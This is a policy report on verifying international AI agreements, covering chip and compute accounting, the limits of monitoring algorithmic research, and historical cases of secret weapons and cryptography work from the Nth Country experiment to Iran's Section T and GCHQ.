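MUF = (1 + 0 − 1) − 1 = −1.

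In a nuclear plant, a negative MUF means that inspectors have found more material than the records account for, and they would suspect a bad measurement. Here it means only that A still knows what it told B. B's accounts balance, at (0 + 1 − 0) − 1 = 0. After an honest transfer, the two laboratories together hold one more idea than they did in January.

If B steals the idea instead, A records no shipment and still has the idea at the end of the year, so its MUF is (1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0. B declares nothing, so its accounts contain only zeros. The equation therefore raises an alarm over the licence but not the theft. Changing the rules so that a shipment no longer reduces A's stock would remove the false alarm, but inspectors would still have no way to catch the thief, because accountancy detects theft by finding a shortfall and copying doesn't cause one.

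The closing stock is also a problem, because inspectors can't count ideas. A training recipe contains hundreds of choices, and inspectors have no instrument for deciding whether a new learning-rate schedule is one idea, part of another idea or just a setting. Nor do ideas have an equivalent of the significant quantity. A country with 4 kg of plutonium is further from a bomb than one with 8 kg, but a laboratory needs only one copy of an idea to use it.

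The other nuclear safeguards, such as seals and swipe samples, work no better for algorithms. An engineer can carry an idea out of a sealed building in their head without breaking the seal. Swipe samples from the desk where someone worked out a new training method will contain no trace of the method.

It is also very hard to prove that someone does not have an idea. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that a country can easily show that it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, but will struggle to show that it has no team anywhere working on one. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty, but a nuclear programme needs a plant, which narrows their search, while a team working on algorithms could be in any office. Harack and colleagues think that governing algorithms would require controls on the people who know them, and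 doubt that monitoring all the relevant people is feasible.

### Counting chips and finding them

For accounting purposes, an AI chip is more like a fuel assembly than like plutonium in solution. It is a single item that can carry a serial number, and a company that ships it no longer has it. In principle, chip accounts could therefore balance exactly.

Accounting for chips could begin at the factory, because so few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, describe the supply chain in *How to Catch a GPU*. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could stop production by closing a handful of plants. Koopmanschap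 and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and researchers could trace 15.7 million of them to a specific company that owns them. They attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and the data centres Epoch had identified held only 15% of the total.

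Inspectors could do much better than this because they could demand declarations, while Epoch worked largely from public sources and looked only for large sites. But if owners failed to declare just 1% of the chips, about 200,000 would be missing, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000.

Inspectors would have a good chance of spotting a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, according to Scher and colleagues, and nearly all of this turns into heat. Including the rest of the server and the cooling, each chip needs about a kilowatt, so the cluster needs about 10 megawatts. Cooling equipment most clearly distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse in satellite pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones.

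A cluster of 1,000 chips needs about 1 megawatt, as do many factories and office blocks. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 chips, which draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car. Someone could also store thousands of switched-off chips in a warehouse, where they would emit no heat or radiation, whereas stored plutonium continues to emit both.

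For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Another reason is that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a violator may not need a large building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely by researchers at RAND, notes that a country could also put a data centre underground or underwater. To build one underwater, it might have to hire one of the few companies that have done so, whose staff might reveal the project.

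### Accounting for what the chips do

Inspectors who have found every chip still don't know what the chips are calculating. Baker and colleagues propose checking this with compute accounting, in effect a material balance for chip time. A data centre has a fixed number of chip-hours in a year, and an hour spent on one job isn't available for another. The operator declares its jobs. Verifiers rerun samples of these jobs on computers they trust, estimate how long each job should have taken, and use power meters or other sensors to estimate how hard the chips worked. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the available time, too little is left for a large secret job.

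Estimates of chip use have the same weakness as measurements at the reprocessing plant. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error is equivalent to 1,000 chips running all year. At half their rated speed, these would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, enough for 16 training runs at the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues expect sizeable errors from any method that measures chips from outside. They limit their proposals to jobs that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because checking smaller jobs would require greater precision.

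Timing matters more for AI than the plutonium example suggests. Those 1,000 chips would need about 23 days for one run of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium after a month can still demand it back, but if they find the chips after a month, the developer may already have copied the finished model to a drive elsewhere. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes that a system that detects a run so late provides "information, not a warning".

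### Four things an agreement might try to control

The table compares fissile material and chips with the two kinds of knowledge an AI agreement would be most concerned about.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Trained models | Algorithmic ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserved: does giving it away leave the owner with less? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Scarce | Yes, because few plants can make it | Yes, because few companies can make them | Only until someone copies or publishes the files | Only until others learn or rediscover them |
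| Emitting | Heat and radiation at all times, and particles during processing | Heat, but only when running | Nothing in storage | Nothing |
| Needing a facility | An enrichment or reprocessing plant to make it | A chip factory to make them and a data centre to use them in bulk | A data centre to train a large one, but only a drive to store it | None to keep them, but chips to test and use them |
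| Countable | By weight, with some error | One by one | Only the copies inspectors know about | No, for lack of a unit |
| Destructible | Reactors can burn it, and plants can dilute enriched uranium | Yes, in front of witnesses | Each copy, but nobody can show that it was the last | Not while anyone remembers them |

While a large AI model is in training, it depends on a building full of chips that inspectors can find and watch. Once training ends, the model is a file that is almost as hard to account for as an idea. This is a strong reason to inspect models during training.

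Nobody can use algorithmic ideas without chips. This is their only property that helps inspectors, and most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on it.

### The case for watching compute

Baker and colleagues compare six resources that go into AI by how specialised each is and how much physical space it takes up. Specialisation matters because inspectors who monitor something with many uses end up prying into hospitals and banks. Only chips do well on both measures. Electricity takes up a lot of space, in power stations and lines, but everyone uses it. Researchers and engineers score in the middle on both. Algorithms for large-scale AI are about as specialised as the chips, but they take up little physical space.

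The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of independent scientists, reaches a similar conclusion and gives more reasons. Frontier AI requires compute, which inspectors can measure and, in large concentrations, detect. Governments can also restrict access to it, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The brief contrasts compute with data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share.

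Harack and colleagues also argue that because the world has a finite amount of computing power, the more of it inspectors can account for in permitted work, the less there can be in prohibited work. This argument does not apply to ideas, because a laboratory that uses a thousand permitted methods can still use a prohibited one. It also assumes that inspectors know the total amount of computing power, so it would fail if someone were producing chips secretly.

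Monitoring chips could also give inspectors some information about the algorithms that run on them. Under one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, hardware in the data centre produces a short string of characters from the code and data of each job. Inspectors can't work out the code or data from the string, but any later change to either would produce a different string. The developer then submits the real code and data to a second data centre, which the rival governments have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the string matches and test whether the job obeyed the rules. Inspectors receive only the result, so the developer would not have to reveal its methods to a rival. The scheme would work only for jobs that run on monitored chips.

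Harack and colleagues judge that inspectors couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports much wider disagreement among experts about building the checks into the chips. The most optimistic expected it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

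### Whether software progress defeats it

The main objection to this strategy is that compute is only a proxy for capability, and software progress keeps changing the relation between the two. Daley distinguishes this problem from ordinary cheating, such as hiding a cluster, which better inspection may uncover. With a better algorithm, a developer can obey every rule and still build the kind of model that the limit was supposed to prevent.

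Algorithmic progress also makes hidden clusters harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: checking that declared sites follow the rules, keeping new chips out of the wrong hands, and finding chips that are already hidden. They think that as the compute needed for a violation falls, inspectors could still do the first two, at greater expense, because they can track each chip. The search for hidden chips would fail first, since small sites look like ordinary buildings and there would be many more buildings to check. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold fall each year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 a year from now, which is already at the limit of what satellites reliably find.

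Koopmanschap and Barten, who support compute monitoring, argue that inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, if they tracked all new chips from then on. The hidden stock could not grow, and would probably shrink as chips broke down. But software progress would make each remaining chip more useful. Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards. Harack and colleagues say the best of these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. As the compute requirement falls, leaving them out becomes harder to defend.

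Harack and colleagues say they allowed for the problem from the start. They assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and they look for methods that would still work. They propose monitoring small data centres as well as large ones, and checking what the chips compute as well as how much. This requires monitoring many more sites. It deals with the objection at any site that inspectors know about, but does much less about sites they don't know about.

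The UN Scientific Advisory Board doesn't address software progress directly. The closest it comes is saying that frontier developers will need more and more compute, whatever their methods. That is probably true, but it doesn't help with a developer who only wants to match last year's frontier using newer methods.

Baker and colleagues concede the most, because they think it is probably not viable to enforce a fixed limit on compute or capability indefinitely. They would instead use verification to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments could understand new capabilities and prepare defences before everyone had those capabilities. Their definition of large-scale work suits this aim because it refers to thousands of high-end chips, so the threshold rises as those chips get faster.

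This answer works well for an agreement meant to give warning or gain time. Daley likewise supports monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run is visible before the model is finished, but not treating compute as a permanent proxy for capability. The answer works poorly for an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which is meant to prevent certain capabilities from existing for decades. Such an agreement has to keep last year's most advanced capabilities from spreading, which requires slowing software progress itself, so their draft restricts research as well as chips.

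Baker and colleagues mention a narrower option, in which governments that needed more time to prepare might limit chip manufacturing and perhaps also "computationally expensive AI algorithmic experiments". Inspectors could enforce the limit on experiments with the same meters and chip records they used for training runs. The limit would slow software progress only to the extent that researchers need large experiments to find better methods.

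## Case histories of secret work done on paper and computers

Weapons designers and codebreakers did secret work with little more than paper and computers long before anyone proposed restricting AI research. Their history gives some idea of how outsiders discover such work and how long it takes. The closest precedent for a treaty ban on software research is a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran that prohibited computer models of nuclear explosives.

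### A bomb design from public sources

In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two young physicists to design an atomic bomb without using any secrets. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, gives the aim as finding out whether "a few capable physicists" with no knowledge of weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified information. (The Nth country was whichever one might get the bomb next.)

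David Dobson and David Pipkorn had both just finished doctorates. Robert Selden, an army officer with a doctorate in low-temperature physics, joined them in March 1965. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember having heard of implosion, the method they eventually used. At his interview, Selden tried to mention everything he knew about nuclear physics, and found it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew.

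The physicists had to design an explosive with a "militarily significant yield", which a small country could build in small numbers to strengthen its position in foreign affairs. They could use any unclassified source as long as they recorded it. They could also request computer runs or experiments by writing to a committee of laboratory staff and specifying exactly what they wanted. The committee stood in for the imaginary country's laboratories and test ranges, and wrote back with the results. Managers insisted on writing because a weapons designer's face might give something away. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, quotes their concern about "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The physicists were also to assume that the country could make any material into any shape, so they did not have to consider manufacturing or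 procurement.

They chose an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. A gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would have been easier. They later wrote that they could have finished one much sooner, but they thought implosion had more potential and found it a more appealing problem. They had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted the final one in September 1966. The experiment took three person-years of work over two and a half years, including about half a person-year of writing.

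The bomb is less certain to have worked than popular accounts suggest. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked the design with computer codes that the three designers did not have, and got different results from theirs. They called confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". They also pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem.

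The historian Alex Wellerstein took up this critique in a 2012 blog post, *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. He noted that censors had removed the report's main conclusions and argued that nobody outside the government had evidence that the experiment had succeeded. The closest evidence was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank had told him the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Documents in the National Security Archive's 2025 collection make this scepticism harder to defend. In them, Frank tells official audiences that the experiment succeeded, and a State Department notice calls the design workable. The bomb would probably have exploded, but neither document gives its yield, which is still secret.

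Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore selected its postdoctoral researchers strictly, and Frank put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, which is still a large pool for a government to recruit from.

A foreign intelligence service watching the three would have seen people reading in a library and requesting computer time. Outsiders know about the experiment because the US government disclosed it. Dobson and Selden briefed officials around the country, and the summary report reached the National Security Archive in the 1990s with most of the physics blacked out. A real Nth country would have been easier to detect, because it would have needed to test its explosive lenses, the blocks of explosive that focus the blast inward. Such tests are noisy and need a firing range. In the experiment they happened only on paper, so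 the result shows how little effort a design takes but is much weaker evidence about how easily a whole weapons programme could be hidden.

According to the National Security Archive's summary, the report also estimated that making 50 kg of plutonium would require a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The three person-years of design work were a small fraction of that effort. If good physicists can recreate the design from library books, a government that wants to stop the spread of bombs has to control the plutonium and uranium.

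Governments had already reached that conclusion. The IAEA was inspecting nuclear material before the experiment began, and the experiment mainly shows why guarding designs would not have been enough. The US government still guards them, though. Its censors removed even the list of public books and articles that the three used, presumably because knowing which ones matter would save the next designer much time.

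### Iran's computer models

The 2015 deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), tried to control design work as well as nuclear material. Section T of its first annex prohibited four activities, beginning with "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The others involved systems for setting off an explosive at many points at once, high-speed and X-ray cameras for studying explosions, and neutron sources driven by explosives. A commission of the parties could approve the detonation systems and cameras for other purposes, but not the computer models. Section T had no expiry date.

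Iran had probably done this kind of modelling before. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), published five months after the deal, concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented, and acknowledged that some of the modelling could also apply to conventional explosives. Iran said it had never modelled a nuclear explosive.

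The evidence came from other governments and from published papers. By November 2011 several governments had given the agency information about Iranian models of component arrangements that made sense only in an implosion bomb. One government later reported a 2009 project on how certain materials behave under extreme conditions. The agency also compared this intelligence with articles by Iranian scientists and found matching passages, dimensions and other parameters.

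According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Iran agreed in May 2014 to answer questions about published work on neutron calculations and its alleged application to compressed materials. Compression matters because implosion bombs compress their fuel, unlike ordinary reactors. Iran attributed the papers to one person's doctoral research and showed inspectors the thesis. It refused to discuss its models of high explosives, saying they concerned conventional weapons. That may have been true, but any country with an army could give the same reason.

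The agency had much more evidence when it investigated a building at Parchin, a military site where it suspected that Iran had installed a large chamber for explosive tests in 2000. It asked for access in February 2012. Satellite pictures then showed people covering the building, replacing its walls and scraping the ground around it. When the agency's director general went inside in September 2015, there was no chamber. But the agency bought more satellite images, which supported earlier signs of a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000. Iran said the building had been used to store chemicals for explosives, but samples from it lacked the compounds that inspectors would expect. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account. Three years of cleaning up had hidden a great deal, but the agency could still get satellite pictures from fifteen years earlier.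 Such pictures would not show whether someone had done a calculation.

Olli Heinonen, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2010, raised this problem with Congress a week after the deal. In *Testimony on 'The Iran Nuclear Deal and Its Impact on Terrorism Financing'*, Heinonen (2015) called the banned design activities "extremely difficult to verify", partly because of their "lack of easy signature to spot". He also criticised the procedure for settling disputes over access, which could take 24 days. Iran could not erase a large plant in that time without leaving traces, but it might erase small-scale work, and deleting a simulation takes only a few minutes. Some of what Iran had concealed in 2003 had left nothing for environmental sampling to find.

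The IAEA had information that when Iran halted its organised weapons effort in late 2003, those involved kept full records of their work. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large collection of these records from a warehouse in Tehran. The collection included an image from a simulation of a nuclear explosion and a chart showing theoretical work and software as central parts of the bomb project. These records were far more direct evidence than matching passages in journal articles, but getting them required a burglary about fifteen years after the work.

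### Could anyone have enforced Section T?

In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters that "our tools are limited" when it came to Section T. Other parts of the deal required Iran to make declarations or open sites to inspection, but he could find no such commitment in Section T. Opponents of the deal took this as an admission that nobody was checking Iran's compliance with that section.

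In *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Carnegie Endowment, 2017), Blanc replied that the IAEA had told its board it was monitoring the section, and that the agency reportedly believed it could do 90 to 95% of the job with its normal powers under the Additional Protocol. Blanc saw little value in asking Iran to declare its past design work, since the answer would almost certainly be incomplete and misleading, and the intelligence available to the agency was more reliable. Publishing exact technical limits might even help Iran, which could then work just below them.

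Some of this is persuasive, but the 90 to 95% is a share of the agency's task, not its chance of catching a violation. Blanc also argued that if anyone had detected banned work, the deal's opponents in the Trump administration would have publicised it. That argument is reasonable for an enrichment plant but weaker for computer models, because outsiders would probably have seen nothing whether or not banned work took place.

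Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*, whose author had confronted foreign governments over Iranian nuclear activities, describes a different defence. Before the nuclear deal, an accuser had to argue about Iran's intentions, because Iran could have innocent reasons for working on centrifuges or special metals. Section T of the deal made any sign of unapproved work a serious breach in itself. Someone would still have to find evidence first, but the IAEA could then demand access, and a refusal could bring back sanctions. Governments had the same intelligence before the deal, but they could not force an inspection.

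The argument works well for equipment. Inspectors who find an X-ray camera of a restricted kind can check whether the commission approved it. The argument works less well for software, because the deal banned models of nuclear explosives but not neutron calculations in general, so someone has to decide whether a program is modeling a nuclear explosive or doing some other neutron calculation.

An AI treaty could avoid that question by banning research more broadly, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. But that would restrict thousands of people who have lawful reasons to work on optimizers, whereas a flat ban on simulating nuclear explosions affects hardly anyone with a lawful reason to do so.

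### Reading a country's journals

Seven years later, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington tried to check Iran's compliance with Section T from published papers alone. For *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, they surveyed several hundred recent Iranian papers and picked out 157 that discussed technology relevant to weapons, with an emphasis on computer modelling. They concluded that Iran was disregarding the ban on models and probably violating it.

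Many of the papers use MCNP, a program from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that follows simulated neutrons through a material. In a 2021 paper, a researcher at Islamic Azad University linked MCNP to a second program to calculate how likely neutrons are to react with various isotopes. Another, from 2018, improves a method for calculating how fast a chain reaction grows or dies away. Weapons designers need that rate as a bomb approaches criticality, the point at which the reaction sustains itself.

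Gorwitz and colleagues have some reason for suspicion, citing a document published by The Times of London in 2009 that described moving equipment to universities and hiring graduate students who might not fully know what their calculations were for. If Iran still works that way, even an honest interview with the student might not reveal the purpose of the work.

However, reactor engineers do the same calculations. Gorwitz and colleagues acknowledge that MCNP has many civilian uses and that universities across the West run it. Some of the papers they list are about a research reactor in Tehran or a small neutron source at Isfahan. They also chose the 157 papers because the subjects looked relevant, so the apparent relevance is to be expected.

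The main findings of Gorwitz and colleagues don't include a comparison with a country that has reactors and physics departments but no weapons programme. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Iran has a secret modelling programme, and that a country with one would produce papers like these 95% of the time. If a country without one would produce them 80% of the time, the papers raise the analyst's estimate only to about 23%. If it would produce them just 10% of the time, the estimate rises to about 70%. Without the comparison, a reader can't tell which of the two rates is closer to the truth. Papers about strongly compressed uranium or plutonium would be better evidence than papers about neutrons in general, because they have fewer innocent explanations.

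Gorwitz and colleagues also concede that open papers may be only "the tip of the iceberg", since real weapons designers would guard their codes. This makes the claim hard to disprove, because even if Iran published nothing on the subject, that would also be consistent with a secret programme.

They add that nobody ever seriously implemented Section T, and that some of its designers thought it was unverifiable. The deal is now effectively no longer in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The United States left it in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had provided most of the powers Blanc relied on. France, Germany and the United Kingdom then triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect on 27 September 2025, although Iran, Russia and China say the three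 had no right to do so.

Inspectors have lost track of the physical programme as well. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November 2026 that they had not entered the sites bombed by the United States and Israel since the attacks of June 2025, and that Iran's highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. Inspectors could still detect the uranium, but they would have to get near it. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on the programme, according to Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*. Paying informants was always one of the few ways to learn about the modelling, and it is now important for learning about the uranium too.

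### What Flyorov noticed

The best-known success in detecting secret work from scientific journals came from noticing that papers had stopped appearing. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942, while stationed near Voronezh as an air force lieutenant, he went to the university library there to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and saw that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

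Flyorov was right. Since 1940 American physicists had been submitting papers on fission to a committee that held back anything that might help Germany. When he visited the library, the United States had no enrichment plants or plutonium reactors for a spy to find, and the army had not yet set up the Manhattan Project. He had detected a weapons programme while it was still mostly laboratory work and calculations, which satellites could not have detected had they existed.

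Flyorov's method depended on the silence being unusually easy to notice. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone, he knew the names of the people who ought to be writing more, and they all stopped publishing at about the same time. A sceptic could still have attributed the silence to radar, which many physicists had left their usual work to develop. Flyorov also could not tell from the silence how the Americans planned to build a bomb or how far they had got. His letter may not have mattered much, because Soviet spies had already obtained a British report in 1941 on the feasibility of a uranium bomb.

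A similar silence among AI companies would be weaker evidence, since they already keep methods from their competitors.

### Hidden discoveries in cryptography

Cryptography resembles AI research more closely than bomb design does. A cipher is an algorithm, and a government that finds a better one, or a way to break someone else's, can benefit without first building a reactor.

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, kept one of the most important discoveries in cryptography secret for 24 years. Until the 1970s, anyone who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In 1969 James Ellis, an engineer at the agency, realised that this might not be necessary if the recipient took part in the encryption, but he couldn't find a practical way to do it. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a 22-year-old mathematician who had joined GCHQ that autumn, heard about the problem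 and solved it one evening in about half an hour, by his own account. He was at home, where the rules didn't allow him to write anything down, so he kept the solution in his head until the next morning.

The method can be shown with small numbers. The receiver picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 5, keeps them secret and publishes their product, 15. To send the message 2, the sender raises it to the 15th power, which gives 32,768, and transmits the remainder after dividing by 15, which is 8. The receiver, knowing the two primes, can work out that cubing reverses the process. The cube of 8 is 512, and dividing 512 by 15 leaves 2. Anyone who can split 15 into 3 and 5 can do the same, but nobody knows how to split the product on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

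Outsiders could not detect this work. GCHQ found the method impractical on the computers of the time and made little early use of it, so there was no product to examine. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976, together with a way of agreeing on a key that Malcolm Williamson had already found at GCHQ. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT produced a method very similar to Cocks's in 1977. None of the five knew of the earlier British work. Diffie later heard a rumour of it and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis would only hint at it. The work became public in December 1997, when GCHQ published the papers, a few weeks after Ellis died.

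Secrecy in this case delayed the public discovery by about four years at most. If inspectors find the same unpublished method in two laboratories, they can't assume that one copied it from the other, because good researchers working on the same problem may reach the same answer independently.

The second example is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed in the early 1970s. The US government published it in full in 1975 and adopted it two years later. Its central components are eight tables that replace one group of bits with another. The designers did not explain how they had chosen the entries, and outsiders could see that the tables weren't random. Since the National Security Agency (NSA) had advised on the design, many suspected that the agency had planted a weakness.

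In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack on ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ, since those patterns leak information about the key. The attack worked very well against several other ciphers, but breaking the Data Encryption Standard (DES) with it took about 2^47 chosen messages, which would be almost impossible to collect in practice. Biham and Shamir also found that even small changes to DES's tables could make the cipher much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, confirmed that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. They had kept it secret at the NSA's request.

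For about fifteen years, the evidence of a secret discovery was in print, and some of the world's best cryptographers were studying it. They noticed something odd but mostly guessed wrong about the reason. Only someone who already knew the attack could see what the tables were for. This is a problem for a rule in the treaty draft that would have inspectors treat an unfamiliar technique in training code as evidence of prohibited research. Inspectors may well notice an odd setting, but they could have great difficulty telling whether it came from a discovery, a habit, or an accident that happened to work.

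In May 2012, security researchers identified Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in Iran and other parts of the Middle East. The Russian company Kaspersky found it while looking for a different program that had been erasing files in Iran. Flame could spread between computers by posing as an official Windows update, which required a digital signature that appeared to come from Microsoft.

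The makers of the Flame malware forged a certificate by attacking MD5, an old method for reducing any file to a 128-bit string. Microsoft's system signed this string rather than the file itself, so a signature on one file was valid for any other file with the same string. The makers obtained a signature on a harmless certificate and copied it to a forged one with a matching string. Academics had already published ways to build such pairs, and had used one in 2008 to forge a certificate themselves. But when the Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens examined Flame's certificate, he found that its makers had used an unpublished variant.

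Stevens had only the forged certificate, not the harmless one it matched. He could still recognise the attack because building a matching pair requires particular patterns of differences between the two files, which leave traces in each, and because he had spent years developing similar attacks. An expert without that background would not have known how its makers had produced the forgery, even with a working copy.

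The forgery dated from 2010 at the latest, so the secret was kept for at least two years while in use, and may have been kept for much longer before that. The makers (the United States and Israel, according to anonymous officials quoted in the American press) had to put their discovery on thousands of other people's computers. An AI company's training code, by contrast, never has to leave the company's own machines.

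### The cases nobody can study

The secret eventually came out in all of these cases, so they are a poor guide to how often secret work stays secret. If GCHQ made a discovery in 1973 and still hasn't released it, that discovery would not appear in this or any other history.

The same problem distorts estimates of the delays. If ten secret discoveries were made in 1976, and the first came to light after 10 years, the second after 20, and so on up to 100, historians in 2026 would know of five of them. They would calculate an average delay of 30 years, when the true average is 55. The 24-year delay at GCHQ and the 16 years between IBM's discovery and Biham and Shamir's paper also come only from discoveries that have already surfaced.

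There is also some bias in the other direction. Secrets that leak within a month rarely become famous, so the well-known cases favour secrets that lasted. Researchers also remember Flyorov's correct guess better than the many times someone wrongly inferred secret work from a lack of published papers. We can't calculate a detection rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many secret projects or false alarms there were.

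Secret weapons work is probably easiest to detect in Iran, because several of the world's best intelligence services have watched the country for decades. Even there, the Brookings defence of Section T acknowledged in 2017 that American intelligence might be "missing a crucial piece of data" about banned design work, or that there might be no such data to find. It warned against using past behaviour as a substitute for evidence. A government that suspected a rival of secret AI research would face the same two possibilities, usually with fewer spies and no record of earlier cheating.

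## Experiments on how much computing power it takes to find, test and copy a method

AI researchers have to train models with a new optimizer and compare the results to find out whether it works. If those experiments took thousands of chips, inspectors could look for secret research in the same places as secret training runs, but experiments that needed only a single server would be almost impossible to spot from outside.

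### What past discoveries cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate how much computing power went into many different discoveries. Barnett works at MIRI, which also published the treaty draft. He listed 36 pretraining innovations from Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are open-weight models whose developers had described their methods in unusual detail. He included only methods that developers had used, which excludes ideas that are widely cited but not needed in practice.

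For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used for all the models in the paper that introduced it, including the comparison runs. He also calculated the combined speed of the chips the researchers had used. The last column below converts his totals into time on one modern server with eight H100s, assuming each chip runs at 40% of its rated 10^15 operations a second, which is normal for training.

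| Innovation | What it does | Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) | Speed of the original hardware, in H100s | Time on an eight-H100 server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 | 3.5 hours |
| AdamW (2018) | Optimizer | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 | 1.5 hours |
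| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 | 12 hours |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides a model's training memory among many chips | Negligible | 50 | Needs more chips |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 | 54 hours |

The eight chips used to produce the Transformer were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. ZeRO's inventors needed hundreds of chips at once but had no reason to finish training a model. A quarter of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Many methods of this kind do the same mathematics faster, so a short test is enough to check them.

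Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute or hardware. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, somewhere between 10^21 and 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have allowed about half. A separate cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half, though not exactly the same ones, since ZeRO stayed within the compute cap but exceeded the hardware cap. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival countries either.

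These amounts of computing require little hardware or electricity. A server with eight H100s, running at 40% of its rated speed, performs 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second, so it takes 3.6 days to perform 10^21. It draws about 10 kilowatts, so in that time it uses about as much electricity as an American home does in a month. A one-gigawatt campus, the scale on which the largest developers now build, draws 100,000 times as much power. Satellite searches reliably find only data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, as much as a thousand of these servers. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let anybody keep two such servers.

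Barnett's totals probably understate the computing power the discoverers used, because papers seldom report failed experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) suggests how much can be left out. The company, which rents out computing power, had two AI coding agents try to improve an optimizer for a small language model. Over two weeks the agents made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 hours on H200s (H100s with more memory), and cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. A paper on the new optimizer might report a few dozen of those runs. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, all 10,000 would have used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

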